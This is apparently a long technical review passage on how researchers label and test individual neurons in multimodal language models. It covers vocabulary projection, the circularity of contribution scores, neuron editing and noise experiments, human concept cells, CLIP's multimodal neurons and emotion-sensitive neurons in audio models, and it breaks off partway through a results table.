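In work from 2026, language models still write and check descriptions, but mostly of sparse-autoencoder features rather than neurons. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a language model up to five of the samples that most strongly activate a feature, each with an image and a question, and has it complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ..." (the prompt calls features neurons). The language model then gets new samples, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and decides whether each one fits the description. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses the same procedure.

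The score is F1, which combines the fraction of samples judged to fit that really activate the feature with the fraction of activating samples that the judge recognized. Adding heatmaps of the model's attention typically raised F1 by about 0.2, which agrees with what Xu and colleagues found when they highlighted active patches.

Including random samples is a clear improvement, since a description now loses points if it also fits pictures that don't activate the feature. But random pictures are easy to tell apart from the ones that do. If a church feature is tested on ten church photos and ten random ones, "outdoor scenes" might fit all the churches and three of the random photos. That description is far too broad, yet its F1 is 0.87. Replacing the random photos with ten of castles and town halls would make the test much harder. F1 also ignores how strongly the feature responds and where in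 the picture, while the correlation accounts for both.

The prompt also includes an instruction for the language model to be specific and not to hedge, so even a feature with no clear theme will get a confident description, and only a low score can reveal the problem.

In *AR&D*, Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) studied features rather than single neurons in audio language models, because they found that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. They collected representative clips for each feature, named the feature with an automatic captioning system, and then checked the names with human listeners and by steering the model.

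These descriptions all depend on which samples are in the dataset. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) tries to avoid this for the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. It gives the model an empty image, turns up one feature in the encoder, and asks the model to describe what it sees. Because there is no photo, background details can't mislead the description. The method also finds simpler visual features that descriptions based on examples tend to miss. The best results came from turning up the feature while also showing the model the images that activate it most strongly.

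## Concepts read from the words a neuron promotes

Researchers can also label a neuron by its output. Every neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and comparing that vector with the model's word vectors shows which words the neuron makes more likely. If those words are "church", "churches" and "Kirche" (German for "church"), the neuron gets the label "church" without a search through photos. These labels are closer to what the model does with a neuron. But researchers usually select the neurons using nearly the same calculation that later supplies the label.

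### A neuron's push toward a word

The model scores each possible next word by the dot product of the word's vector with the final vector of the residual stream. Because that final vector is a running sum, the score for a word $t$ splits into separate terms:

$$u_t \cdot h^L = u_t \cdot h^0 + \sum_{l} u_t \cdot a^l + \sum_{l}\sum_{i} o_i^l\,(w_i^l \cdot u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the vector of word $t$, $h^0$ is the vector that enters the first layer, and $a^l$ is what attention adds in layer $l$. Neuron $i$ in that layer has the activation $o_i^l$ and the output vector $w_i^l$. All of this happens at the last position, where the model is about to write the next word. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, call the term for a single neuron its contribution score:

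$$s_{i,t} = o_i\,(w_i \cdot u_t)$$

The part in brackets is the same for every input. Vocabulary projection means computing it for every word in the vocabulary and listing the words with the highest values. The idea comes from research on text models. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (Sato and Takagi, 2025) traces it to Geva and colleagues, who described the input weights of a feed-forward layer as keys and its output vectors as stored values, many of which people can interpret.

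Suppose the residual stream has only three coordinates, the vector for "church" is (2, 1, 0) and the vector for "snow" is (0, 1, 2). Here are three made-up neurons:

| Neuron | Activation | Output vector | Push toward "church" | Push toward "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (0.5, 0.2, 0) | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 10 | (0.2, −0.4, 0.5) | 0 | 6 |
| C | −2 | (−0.6, −0.3, 0) | 3 | 0.6 |

For neuron A, the dot product with "church" is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, and multiplying by the activation gives 3.6. Neuron B is by far the most active, but its dot product with "church" is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so it contributes nothing to the score for "church". Neuron C's output vector points away from "church", which would put the word near the bottom of the neuron's vocabulary projection, but because its activation is negative, the neuron makes "church" more likely.

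Pan and colleagues write their formula for a network without gates, although the LLaMA-2 models they study have gates. In a gated network, the score is correct only if the activation includes both the Swish output and the input product as factors.

The score also covers only the direct route from a neuron to a word. A neuron in layer 5 that detects steeples might make "church" more likely by making later neurons fire, but it would score about zero if its own output vector pointed nowhere near "church". The score also leaves out attention's contributions and activations at every position but the last. Most of the information about an object is in its visual tokens, so the list may miss the neurons that recognize the church in the picture and contain only those that help to write the word.

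The model normalizes the final vector before comparing it with the word vectors, a step that Pan and colleagues omit as an approximation. Dividing the whole vector by its size doesn't change which neuron contributes most at a given position, but normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which can change the ranking of neurons. Probabilities also depend only on the differences between words' scores, so a neuron that raises every word's score by 2 has a contribution score of 2 for "church" but leaves its probability unchanged.

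### Picture neurons in a model trained only on text

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for neurons that turn pictures into words in a model that joined an image encoder, BEiT, to a language model, GPT-J. BEiT had been trained only on images and GPT-J only on text. Both stayed frozen, and the only connection between them was a single linear layer trained on captioned images.

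To find the neurons, they multiplied each activation by a gradient, which measures how much the score of a caption word would rise if the activation rose slightly. Unlike the contribution score, the gradient includes effects that pass through later layers. For a neuron in the last layer, leaving normalization aside, the gradient is $w_i \cdot u_t$, so the two scores are equal. Gradients are slower to compute because they require an extra backward pass through the model.

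One of the neurons, unit 2019 in layer 14, responds to horses in images and promotes related words. Another, unit 9058 in layer 12, promotes words such as "swim", "fishes" and "water", and the project page shows it responding most strongly to image regions containing water. Schwettmann and colleagues also report that such neurons respond to the same visual concept in different images and causally affect the captions.

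GPT-J's weights never changed, so the words unit 9058 promotes must have been learned from text alone. Training added a linear layer that maps pictures of water to vectors that activate the unit. This is good evidence that a model can reuse a text neuron for images. The reuse is less surprising given that the linear layer was trained to produce correct captions and could do so only by activating neurons that already promoted the right words.

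Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation from image to text happens inside the language model, because the visual tokens entering it didn't seem to encode anything readable. But Krojer and colleagues found readable matches for most visual tokens when they compared the tokens with vectors from sentences, so some of what the neurons seemed to translate may already have been readable in the tokens.

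### The church neurons

Pan and colleagues wanted a faster method that would work on ordinary multimodal models. They used LLaVA (the 13-billion-parameter version), InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, all from 2023. Each model described 1,000 photos from Flickr in a few words. For every noun in a description, the researchers computed each neuron's contribution score just before the model wrote the noun, and called the highest-scoring neurons "multi-modal". Most of these were in the later layers, as expected, because the score counts only direct effects.

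One photo shows a church in the snow. These are the three neurons in LLaVA with the highest scores for "church":

| Neuron | Words it promotes most |
|---|---|
| Layer 31, unit 9192 | church, Church, churches, Kirche, Kirchen |
| Layer 34, unit 8761 | religious, Relig, relig, religion, Catholic |
| Layer 39, unit 9669 | Church, Luther, Bishop, Orth, church |

For comparison, Pan and colleagues also selected neurons by activation alone and by an adapted version of the gradient method. In LLaVA, the most active neuron promotes a blank, "1", a hyphen, a line break and an opening bracket, and the top neuron by gradient promotes fragments such as "dex" and "igung". The gradient method does better in mPLUG-Owl2, where its top three neurons include one for snow and winter and another whose first two words are "church" and "Church".

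Across all the photos, they took the top ten neurons for each noun and measured how similar in meaning the noun was to the words those neurons promote. Two of their automatic measures, BERTScore and MoverScore, gave these averages:

| Model | BERTScore: activation | BERTScore: gradient | BERTScore: contribution | MoverScore: activation | MoverScore: gradient | MoverScore: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
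| LLaVA | 0.236 | 0.652 | 0.794 | 0.664 | 0.678 | 0.730 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.626 | 0.339 | 0.726 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.706 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.360 | 0.620 | 0.730 | 0.664 | 0.675 | 0.715 |

The contribution score ranks first in every comparison, including on a third measure, BLEURT. Neurons that promote punctuation and fragments already reach a MoverScore of about 0.66, so the meaningful figure is the margin by which the others exceed that baseline, which is at most 0.07.

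To measure specificity, Pan and colleagues took the top neuron from each photo and compared its scores for related and random words. In LLaVA, the average score was 3.549 for the most related word and 0.018 for a random one. The figures were 2.504 and 0.005 in InstructBLIP, and 1.949 and 0.002 in mPLUG-Owl2. They also report averages over 5, 10 and 50 words. In all three models, the average over 50 related words is a fifth of the average over ten, up to rounding. That would be right only if words 11 to 50 added nothing to the total, so probably only ten words were counted and the sum was divided by 50.

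### Why "church" neurons decode to "church"

These results are less impressive than they look because the selection and the evaluation both use $w_i \cdot u_t$. Pan and colleagues select a neuron for "church" if its activation times $w_i \cdot u_{\text{church}}$ is large. They then list the words for which $w_i \cdot u_t$ is largest and find "church" among them.

This establishes little, because random neurons could produce the same result. Suppose all of the roughly 550,000 neurons in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA had random output vectors and equal activations, and that word vectors were all the same length and pointed in unrelated directions. The neuron that promoted "church" most strongly would then promote it about 4.6 standard deviations more than average. A neuron's top word, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, is typically only about 4.0 standard deviations above the average. So "church"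 would usually be the top word for the neuron that promoted it most, even though the network had learned nothing about churches. In a real model, "churches" and "Kirche" would probably also rank high, because their vectors resemble the vector for "church".

In *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024) left the contribution score out of a table of decoded words because "its attribution score is exactly this probability".

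The specificity scores are circular in two ways. Pan and colleagues chose the neurons by how strongly they promote a word, then defined the "related" words as the ones each neuron promotes most. Any vector has a larger dot product with its best matches than with random words. A variation uses other nouns from the same photo instead. In a picture of a hotel lobby, the neuron for "desk" scores 1.00 for "desk" on a normalized scale and at most 0.01 for the seven other nouns. But these scores still include $w_i \cdot u_t$. The neuron could be equally active before every noun and still score close to zero for another noun, such as "mural", because its output vector doesn't point toward that word.

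Some of the decoded lists describe strings of letters rather than concepts. If the vocabulary splits a noun into pieces, Pan and colleagues score only the first piece. For "toy", one of LLaVA's top neurons promotes "to", "into" and the Chinese character for "to", so it looks like a neuron for the preposition. For the "flytrap" in "Venus flytrap", one neuron promotes "file", "fake" and "flower", and another promotes "Fred" and "Frederick". In two captions from other photos, "fence" and "fists" share three of their top four neurons, probably because both words begin with the piece "f".

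Individual rows in the paper's appendix table may also be unreliable. For one photo of a motorcycle, the table lists the same neurons for InstructBLIP as for LLaVA, including some from layers 33 to 36, which InstructBLIP's language model doesn't have.

### Tests that could have come out differently

Several of the other experiments by Pan and colleagues at least partly avoid this circularity, because their results also depend on when the neurons are active or on what happens when they are changed.

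In one of these, they shuffled the visual tokens before they entered the language model and selected neurons again for every noun that was still in the caption. In all three models, more of the selected neurons stayed the same than with the gradient method. For a photo of a tree with white flowers, LLaVA wrote the same caption and had the same top four neurons for all six nouns, even though the activations might have depended on the order of the patches. Shuffling is a mild change, though, because each token keeps the context that the image encoder gave it. The result also depends on the sentence containing the noun. In a photo of a girl in a doorway, the caption changed from a girl "standing in a doorway" to a stone wall "with a doorway", and only one of the top four neurons for "doorway" remained.

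They also took five photos for each of twelve common nouns, such as "dog", "beach" and "house", selected the top 100 neurons for each photo, and counted how many appeared in all five lists. The overlap was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. With the gradient method, the overlap was mostly under 10% in LLaVA, 30% in InstructBLIP and 20% in mPLUG-Owl2.

Five random lists of 100 neurons would have almost nothing in common, so an overlap of 20 neurons is far above chance. But the score favors overlap, because the word is the same for all five photos, so $w_i \cdot u_t$ stays fixed and only the activations have to recur. These activations occur just before the model writes "dog", so the shared neurons might respond to the upcoming word rather than to the animal. Photos of dogs that the model describes as "a pet" would help distinguish these two explanations.

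Some of the overlap may have nothing to do with dogs. Unit 212 in layer 39, the punctuation neuron that was most active for the church photo, is also among the top contributors for "toy", "dirt", "fence" and "fists". A neuron that is always very active can score well for many nouns even if it promotes each one only slightly. Correcting for this would require measuring the overlap between photos of dogs and photos of, say, houses, which Pan and colleagues don't report.

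They also made heatmaps of where the selected neurons are active in the image, and report that these mainly highlight the named object. This is real evidence, because they selected the neurons without using activations on visual tokens. But they give only examples, all from LLaVA. The accompanying masks show the most active 5% of the image, so they would highlight something even for a neuron with no visual preference.

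### Noise and edits

Two further experiments changed the neurons. In one, Pan and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the output vectors of the top five neurons for a noun. Before this change, LLaVA described one photo as a tree with many branches and leaves against a blue sky.

| Neurons given noise | Result |
|---|---|
| Top five for "sky" | A fluent caption about a palm tree, without the sky |
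| Top five for "leaves" | A caption without leaves that brings in a town in Florida |
| Top five for "tree" | Repeated phrases about "Hamon's Garden" |
| Top five for "branches" | A string of meaningless syllables |
| Five random neurons | The original caption, unchanged |

Adding noise to the neurons for a concept sometimes removes its word from the text and sometimes turns the whole text to gibberish. For one photo, noise in the neurons for "hat" removed the hat from the text but also changed "a man" to "a person".

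The comparison with random neurons is weaker than it looks. A neuron's output vector is multiplied by its activation before it enters the residual stream, so adding noise to an inactive neuron has almost no effect. Most random neurons are probably close to inactive on a given token, while the selected ones are active by design. The noise is also large compared with the original weights. Across LLaVA's 5,120 coordinates, it adds a random vector about 36 units long, whereas typical weights in such models suggest that the original output vector is only one or two units long. Adding this noise to any five strongly active neurons might therefore disrupt the caption. Pan and colleagues also selected neurons by activation alone, which would have been a suitable control, but they don't report a noise test on those.

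The editing experiment replaces one word with another. To turn "cat" into "monkey", an algorithm adjusts the output vectors of the top five neurons for "cat" so that they push more toward "monkey" and less toward "cat", with a penalty for large changes. Every step of the adjustment is along the difference between the two word vectors, so for a neuron with a positive activation the result has the form

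$$w' = w + c\,(u_{\text{monkey}} - u_{\text{cat}})$$

where $c$ is a positive number. LLaVA's caption changed from "a white cat sleeping in a tree" to "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". With other targets, the models described a white iPhone lying on a tree stump and "a white food in a tree". mPLUG-Owl2 produced "a clock clocking in a tree trunk".

The formula shows that the neuron's original meaning hardly matters, because writing "monkey minus cat" into any sufficiently active neuron would have a similar effect. It matters more whether the edit carries over to other photos. Pan and colleagues changed "bird" to "cat" using a picture of a bird on a beach. The edited model then also described a bird in a puddle as a cat, while its caption for a river without birds stayed the same. The neurons were therefore active enough for both birds, but the river is an easy comparison because its caption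 mentions no animal. If the edited model had also called a dog a cat, the neurons would have responded to animals, or to the subject of the sentence, rather than to birds.

### Different neurons for writing and drawing

Fang and colleagues extended the contribution score to models that also generate images. In GILL, one of the two they studied, the language model's final vector goes to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A concept such as "dog" can then have two sets of neurons, one for writing the word and one for generating an image of a dog.

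The text score starts from the same product as Pan and colleagues' score, but is set to zero unless the target word is the one the neuron promotes most. This makes the score even more circular. For images, a segmentation model finds the dog in the generated picture, and a second tool estimates how much each coordinate of the final vector matters for that region. This is meant to exclude the background, such as the lawn behind the dog. If $R$ is the vector of these weights, a neuron's score is $o_i\,(w_i \cdot R)$.

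To include neurons that act through later layers, Fang and colleagues then convert the scores and the raw activations into shares, with each set adding up to 100% over all neurons, and use the larger of each neuron's two shares. For the three made-up neurons above, the score shares for "church" are 63% for A, 2% for B and 35% for C. But B's activation of 10 gives it an activation share of over 99%, so B becomes the top "church" neuron. A high activation may mean that a neuron has indirect effects, but not that those effects concern churches.

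In GILL, the words promoted by the selected text neurons had an average BERTScore of 0.640, compared with 0.624 for neurons selected by activation and 0.618 for those selected by the plain contribution score. These differences are small relative to the reported spreads of about 0.04 to 0.06. Selection by activation alone did oddly well here, given how badly it did in LLaVA.

The neurons selected when GILL writes about a concept overlap only partly with those selected when it draws the concept. For a girl riding a horse, the same neuron ranked first in both tasks. For a dog, two different neurons ranked first, but both are in layer 24 and promote "dogs", so a single layer can have more than one neuron for the same concept. Fang and colleagues also had GILL describe and draw each concept ten times. The share of neurons selected all ten times was higher with their method than with the other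 methods, by 16.83% on average.

They then edited images, for example by turning a boy into a girl, and measured how much they had to change the neurons to do so. In the text they report a change nearly 15% smaller than with the best competing method, but their table of three edits shows advantages of only about 1.5% to 3.3%.

### Removing the object from the picture

One way to avoid this circularity is to select neurons by their response to the object and only then look at the words they promote. Sato and Takagi partly did this with a version of MiniGPT-4 built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They took three photos of each of 30 kinds of object and used software to replace the object with a plausible background. They first kept neurons whose activation on at least one visual token fell by more than a threshold when the object was removed. From these, they kept the neurons for which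 activation times gradient showed a large enough effect on the object's name. This second step still depends on the object's name, but not on the words the neuron promotes. Sato and Takagi set both thresholds by hand for each object.

To test the neurons, they added noise to their activations on the visual tokens. They then checked whether the caption still named the object, and whether captions of photos with other objects still named those. These are the averages over all objects and noise levels:

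| How the neurons were selected | Target object gone from caption | Other objects still named |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 75% | 37% |
| Contribution score | 37% | 74% |
| Two-stage filter | 77% | 70% |

The two-stage filter has the best balance. When the neurons it selected were disturbed, MiniGPT-4 described a bear on a rock as a large, dark-haired man, and a giraffe as a mother holding a baby. The model evidently still detected a living thing but no longer identified it. Sato and Takagi used only photos whose object the intact model had named, so 70% means that three in ten of the other objects also disappeared from the captions.

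However, the comparison is unfair to the contribution score because it tests the score at token positions it wasn't designed for. Pan and colleagues defined the score at the last position, where the model generates the word, but Sato and Takagi averaged it over the visual tokens and added the noise at those tokens.

### When the two kinds of label disagree

Sato and Takagi selected neurons partly by their response to an object, so their lists can be used to compare input-side and output-side labels. For a bicycle, unit 7122 in layer 21 promotes "bi", "cy" and "cycle", so the two labels agree. Pan and colleagues found the same unit, with almost the same words, among the top neurons for "motorcycle" in mPLUG-Owl2. Both models are built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, so the neuron presumably comes from there. The two teams found it independently, with different photos and selection methods,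 which is better evidence for a label than any of the similarity scores.

Unit 1308 in layer 29 passed both stages of the filter, so it responded to the pizza and helped the model to name it. Judging by what it responds to, "pizza" would be a reasonable first guess at its concept, but the words it promotes most are "dorf", "tring", "jú", "ça" and "SError", which have no apparent connection to food. The neuron may work through later layers, in which case the words it promotes directly would not show its role. Or its output vector may not be close to any word, since vocabulary projection always returns the closest words, however distant they are.

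A neuron can also have a clear output-side label that doesn't fit the picture. InstructBLIP correctly described one photo as a pitcher plant, but its top neuron for "pitcher" promotes "pitch", "itch" and "baseball". Someone who read only those words would think the model had mistaken the plant for something to do with sport. The neuron apparently helps to write part of the word "pitcher", which names both the plant and the baseball player. An input-side description might have mentioned plants, baseball or both, depending on the photos in the dataset.

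### Concepts spread over hundreds of neurons

In *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) selected neurons without using the target word. This also let them study concepts such as "fire hydrant", whose names the contribution score reduces to their first piece. They studied LLaVA-NeXT and Janus-Pro, a 2025 model that can both analyze and generate images.

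For each of 80 concepts, they generated images with Stable Diffusion and used its attention to locate the concept in each image. They replaced the patches showing it with noise inside the model's image encoder, and had the model caption each image with and without the noise. A neuron's score for an image is its average activation over the whole caption without the noise, minus its average over the whole caption with the noise. The 100 highest-scoring neurons form that image's list.

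Instead of declaring a neuron to be for dogs or not, Wang and colleagues give it a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Mathematicians call a collection with such degrees a fuzzy set. The degree is based on the product

$$c \cdot s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\text{average difference}}$$

where $c$ is the share of images in which the neuron made the list, and $s$ uses only those images. They rescale the products so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Suppose a neuron makes the list in 150 of 200 images with an average difference of 4. Its product is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Another neuron makes it in only 20 images, with an average difference of 9, and its product is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If the products range from 0.1 to 2.1, the degrees are 0.7 and 0.1. Consistency therefore counts for more than an occasional strong response.

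Wang and colleagues kept the top fifth of the neurons for each concept. That left an average of 601 neurons per concept in LLaVA-NeXT (0.17% of those they examined) and 847 in Janus-Pro (0.26%). The rankings were similar for related concepts and much less similar for unrelated ones, so many of these neurons probably respond to something broader than one kind of object.

The selection never used the word, but the neurons' output words still matched the concept about as well as those of neurons selected by the contribution score. In LLaVA-NeXT, the BERTScore was 0.560, against 0.549 for the contribution score and 0.533 for gradients. In Janus-Pro, the three values were 0.534, 0.530 and 0.527. Wang and colleagues computed the scores only for neurons they considered interpretable, which weakens this evidence against the circularity objection. Neurons like the "dorf" and "tring" one would presumably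 have been excluded. The scores therefore don't measure how often a neuron that responds to a concept also promotes words for it.

They also compared the regions of real photos where the neurons are most active with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. In one picture of a chair, the overlap (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover) was 0.52 for their neurons, 0.34 for gradient-selected neurons and 0.31 for neurons with high contribution scores. The activation maps average hundreds of neurons, so a map can match the outline well even if each neuron detects chairs poorly.

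Setting fewer than 1% of neurons to zero, including some selected for question words such as "where", lowered LLaVA-NeXT's performance on questions about photos by around 10%. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero made a negligible difference. Strengthening the selected neurons in proportion to their membership raised accuracy on one set of questions only from 64.51% to 64.74%. Which neurons matter may also depend on the question. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) presents a newer method that takes the task into account when ranking neurons.

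Fuzzy sets describe neurons more realistically than a label like "the dog neuron", because one neuron can belong to several concepts and one concept can involve hundreds of neurons. But the formula still scores each neuron separately. Two neurons that always fire together and have the same effect would both get a high degree of membership, and so would two neurons that the model needs in combination. Researchers would have to switch the neurons off one at a time and then together to tell these cases apart.

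## What makes a neuron multimodal

Researchers call a neuron "multimodal" in at least four senses. It may respond to a photo, a drawing and the written name of the same thing. It may turn information from an image into a word, like the horse and water units in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. It may fire on both visual tokens and text tokens, the sense Xu and colleagues used for LLaVA. Or the model may need it for the same ability in two modalities, such as recognizing anger in a voice and in a face. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) similarly looks for neurons that are consistently active on inference tasks in both a text model and a vision-language model.

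A neuron can be multimodal in one sense and not in another. LLaVA's zebra neuron fires on visual and text tokens, but the words it responds to don't name zebras. InstructBLIP's "pitcher" neuron helped the model produce a word from a picture of a plant, but it seems to be tied to the word rather than the plant. Qwen2-Audio relies on the neurons that Huang and colleagues selected using recorded speech to process both sound and text, but nothing suggests that these neurons respond to the same meaning in both.

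### Concept cells in the human brain

The idea that one neuron can respond to a photo, a drawing and the name of the same thing comes from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from 993 units in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, in eight epilepsy patients. Doctors had implanted electrodes in these patients to find where their seizures started. Neurons here are living cells, and a "unit" is an electrical signal that researchers attribute to one cell or a few neighbouring cells.

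Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. If a picture triggered a response, the researchers later showed the patient three to eight different pictures of the same subject. They counted a response only if the unit's firing rose more than five standard deviations above its baseline average. By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these units responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures.

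One unit fired for all seven photos of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own but hardly at all for the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photos of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also responded to pictures of her in her Catwoman costume, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. One patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a unit in this patient's brain responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". The buildings look somewhat alike, which could explain the response to both of them but not the response to the words.

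Only eight of the 132 units responded selectively to both a subject and its written name. More recently, Niediek, Reber and colleagues recorded from 17 patients for *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026). They use the term "concept cell" only for units that respond to exactly one picture and to the written name of what it shows. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, only 86 (27%) also responded to the name, and the researchers could not have distinguished these from the rest with pictures alone.

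The patients in that study also learned a story made up of the pictures and then recalled it item by item. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more while the patient was trying to remember the subject they respond to, in the five seconds before its picture appeared. Nothing on the screen related to that subject at the time, so the cells can't have been responding to the look of a picture or the shape of a word.

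Photos and written names are both visual. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a 2009 follow-up study that added spoken names. One unit fired for three photos of Oprah Winfrey and for her name, both written and spoken. It also responded, less strongly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

The Aniston unit wasn't exclusive either. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, so its concept may have been the series rather than the actress. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that the brain has one cell per person, partly because they had so easily found pictures that cells responded to. If a cell responded to only one of the thousands of people and things a patient knows, a set of fewer than a hundred pictures would rarely include it. Each cell therefore probably responds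 to more people and things than the researchers had time to show.

### The Spider-Man neuron

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for similar neurons in CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder together with a text encoder so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The "neurons" in this study are channels in the last convolutional layer of the image encoder, not hidden units of a language model.

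The researchers used three methods to find out what a neuron responds to. They collected the dataset images that activated it most, optimized an artificial image to activate it as strongly as possible, and turned English words into images to see which ones it responded to. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable so far. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be from about 64% to 88%.

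OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes the best-known example, a neuron that responds to photos of spiders, an image of the word "spider", and Spider-Man in costume or drawn. The Halle Berry unit responds to the same kinds of input. But the spider neuron's inputs all enter CLIP's image encoder as pixels, so it can't be multimodal in the sense that Xu and colleagues use for LLaVA. Goh and colleagues did not focus on whether the image neurons match the text encoder, since a match is expected from CLIP's training.

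They also labelled about 650 images from across the whole range of activations of a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Among images with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% related to Trump. Photos of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, produced weaker activations.

Another neuron, which responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", shows a bigger difference between strong and medium activations. Its strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seem mostly related to ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would label it "East Africa" and miss that it usually responds to what people look like. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares such neurons to topics, because they respond to things that tend to occur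 together, and warns that calling them "concept neurons" might lead people to read too much into them.

### Reading "dog" or recognizing dogs

Suppose a neuron in an image encoder fires on photos of dogs and on a sign that says "dog". It might represent dogs in both cases, or it might respond to fur in the photos and to the shape of the three letters on the sign. Varying the spelling and the meaning separately would help distinguish these possibilities, while showing it more "dog" signs would not. Useful test words include "dig", which looks like "dog" but means something else, and "puppy", which looks different but means almost the same thing.

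Goh and colleagues' images of words provide some evidence that a neuron can respond to meaning rather than letter shapes. A neuron for the color yellow also fires on the words "banana" and "lemon", and a "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". These words have little in common except what they mean or bring to mind, so letter shapes are a poor explanation. But the researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. They also found a neuron for the ending "-ing" whose response depends roughly on how many letters one would have to change to get that ending.

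Some neurons seem to combine several meanings because the words for them have similar spellings. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. If researchers had tested it only with photos of Philadelphia and the word "Philadelphia", it would have looked like a multimodal neuron specific to the city.

Later research on image encoders has produced mixed results. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) cites two studies of CLIP from 2022. Materzyńska and colleagues found that the image encoder matches pictures of words to photos of what the words describe. Lemesle and colleagues found that the encoder does not share representations between word meanings and images, and that the form of a written word dominates over its meaning.

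In a full vision-language model, reading and recognizing may be a single process. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) examined the attention heads that Qwen3-VL-8B uses to transcribe words in pictures. When the researchers redirected these heads to parts of the image without text, the model produced words for what those parts showed. The model can therefore use the same components to read "dog" on a sign and to name a dog in a picture, although these components are attention heads, not neurons.

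A neuron that responds to the meaning of "dog" may fire at the written word even when the picture contains no dog. Goh and colleagues added the word "trash" to 1,000 photos, and a classifier built on CLIP's neurons labelled 95.4% of them as waste containers. When they added "$$$" instead, it labelled 36.4% of the photos as piggy banks. CLIP has a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to "$$$", and OpenAI reports that forcing this neuron to fire can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. An auditor who saw the neuron fire would know that the image related to money, but not whether it showed an object or text.

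Models that take text separately from images allow a stricter test, because the photo goes through the image encoder and the word comes from the prompt. Some LLaVA neurons, such as the one for doughnuts, respond to both the photo and the word, but such neurons may be uncommon in models trained to align images and text. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that concepts extracted from these models' embeddings tend to be active only for images or only for text. These concepts are learned directions rather than neurons, as are the CLIP features that Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) sorted by dominant modality.

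### Emotion neurons in models that take speech

Emotion is convenient for testing neurons across modalities because a voice, a face and a sentence can all express anger. The first step is to find neurons for anger in one modality. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, did this for speech in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They used three collections of recordings with emotion labels (IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast) and asked the models to choose the speaker's emotion from a list. They changed the order of the options between recordings so that a preference for one option number could not favor any emotion.

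They kept only recordings that the model had classified correctly and computed how often each neuron fired for each emotion. A neuron counted as firing if its Swish factor was above zero. They then compared four ways of ranking the neurons. Two of these were the plain firing rate and the entropy score that Tang and colleagues had used for languages. The other two were

$$\text{deviation} = \left|P_e - \bar{P}\right|, \qquad \text{margin} = P_{(1)} - P_{(2)}$$

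where $P_e$ is the firing rate for emotion $e$, $\bar{P}$ is the average over all emotions, and $P_{(1)}$ and $P_{(2)}$ are the neuron's highest and second-highest rates. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of tokens for anger, 55% for sadness and 10% for each of three other emotions. Its average is 29%, so its deviation for anger is a high 31 points, but its margin is only 5. Unlike the margin, the deviation doesn't penalize a neuron that responds to two emotions, and because it ignores the sign, it can even select an "anger neuron" that fires unusually rarely for anger.

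For each emotion, they selected the top 0.5% of neurons (about 2,650 in Qwen2.5-Omni) and set their gate values to zero, which removes the neurons' whole output. The table shows the change in the models' accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three collections. "Same" means recordings of the emotion used to select the neurons, and "other" means recordings of the other emotions.

| Ranking | Qwen2.5-Omni: same | Other | Kimi-Audio: same | Other | Audio Flamingo 3: same | Other |
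|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | −7.6 | −7.3 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −34.6 | −35.3 |
| Entropy | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −6.5 | −1.9 |
| Deviation | −13.1 | +0.2 | −13.6 | −1.3 | −15.2 | −2.0 |
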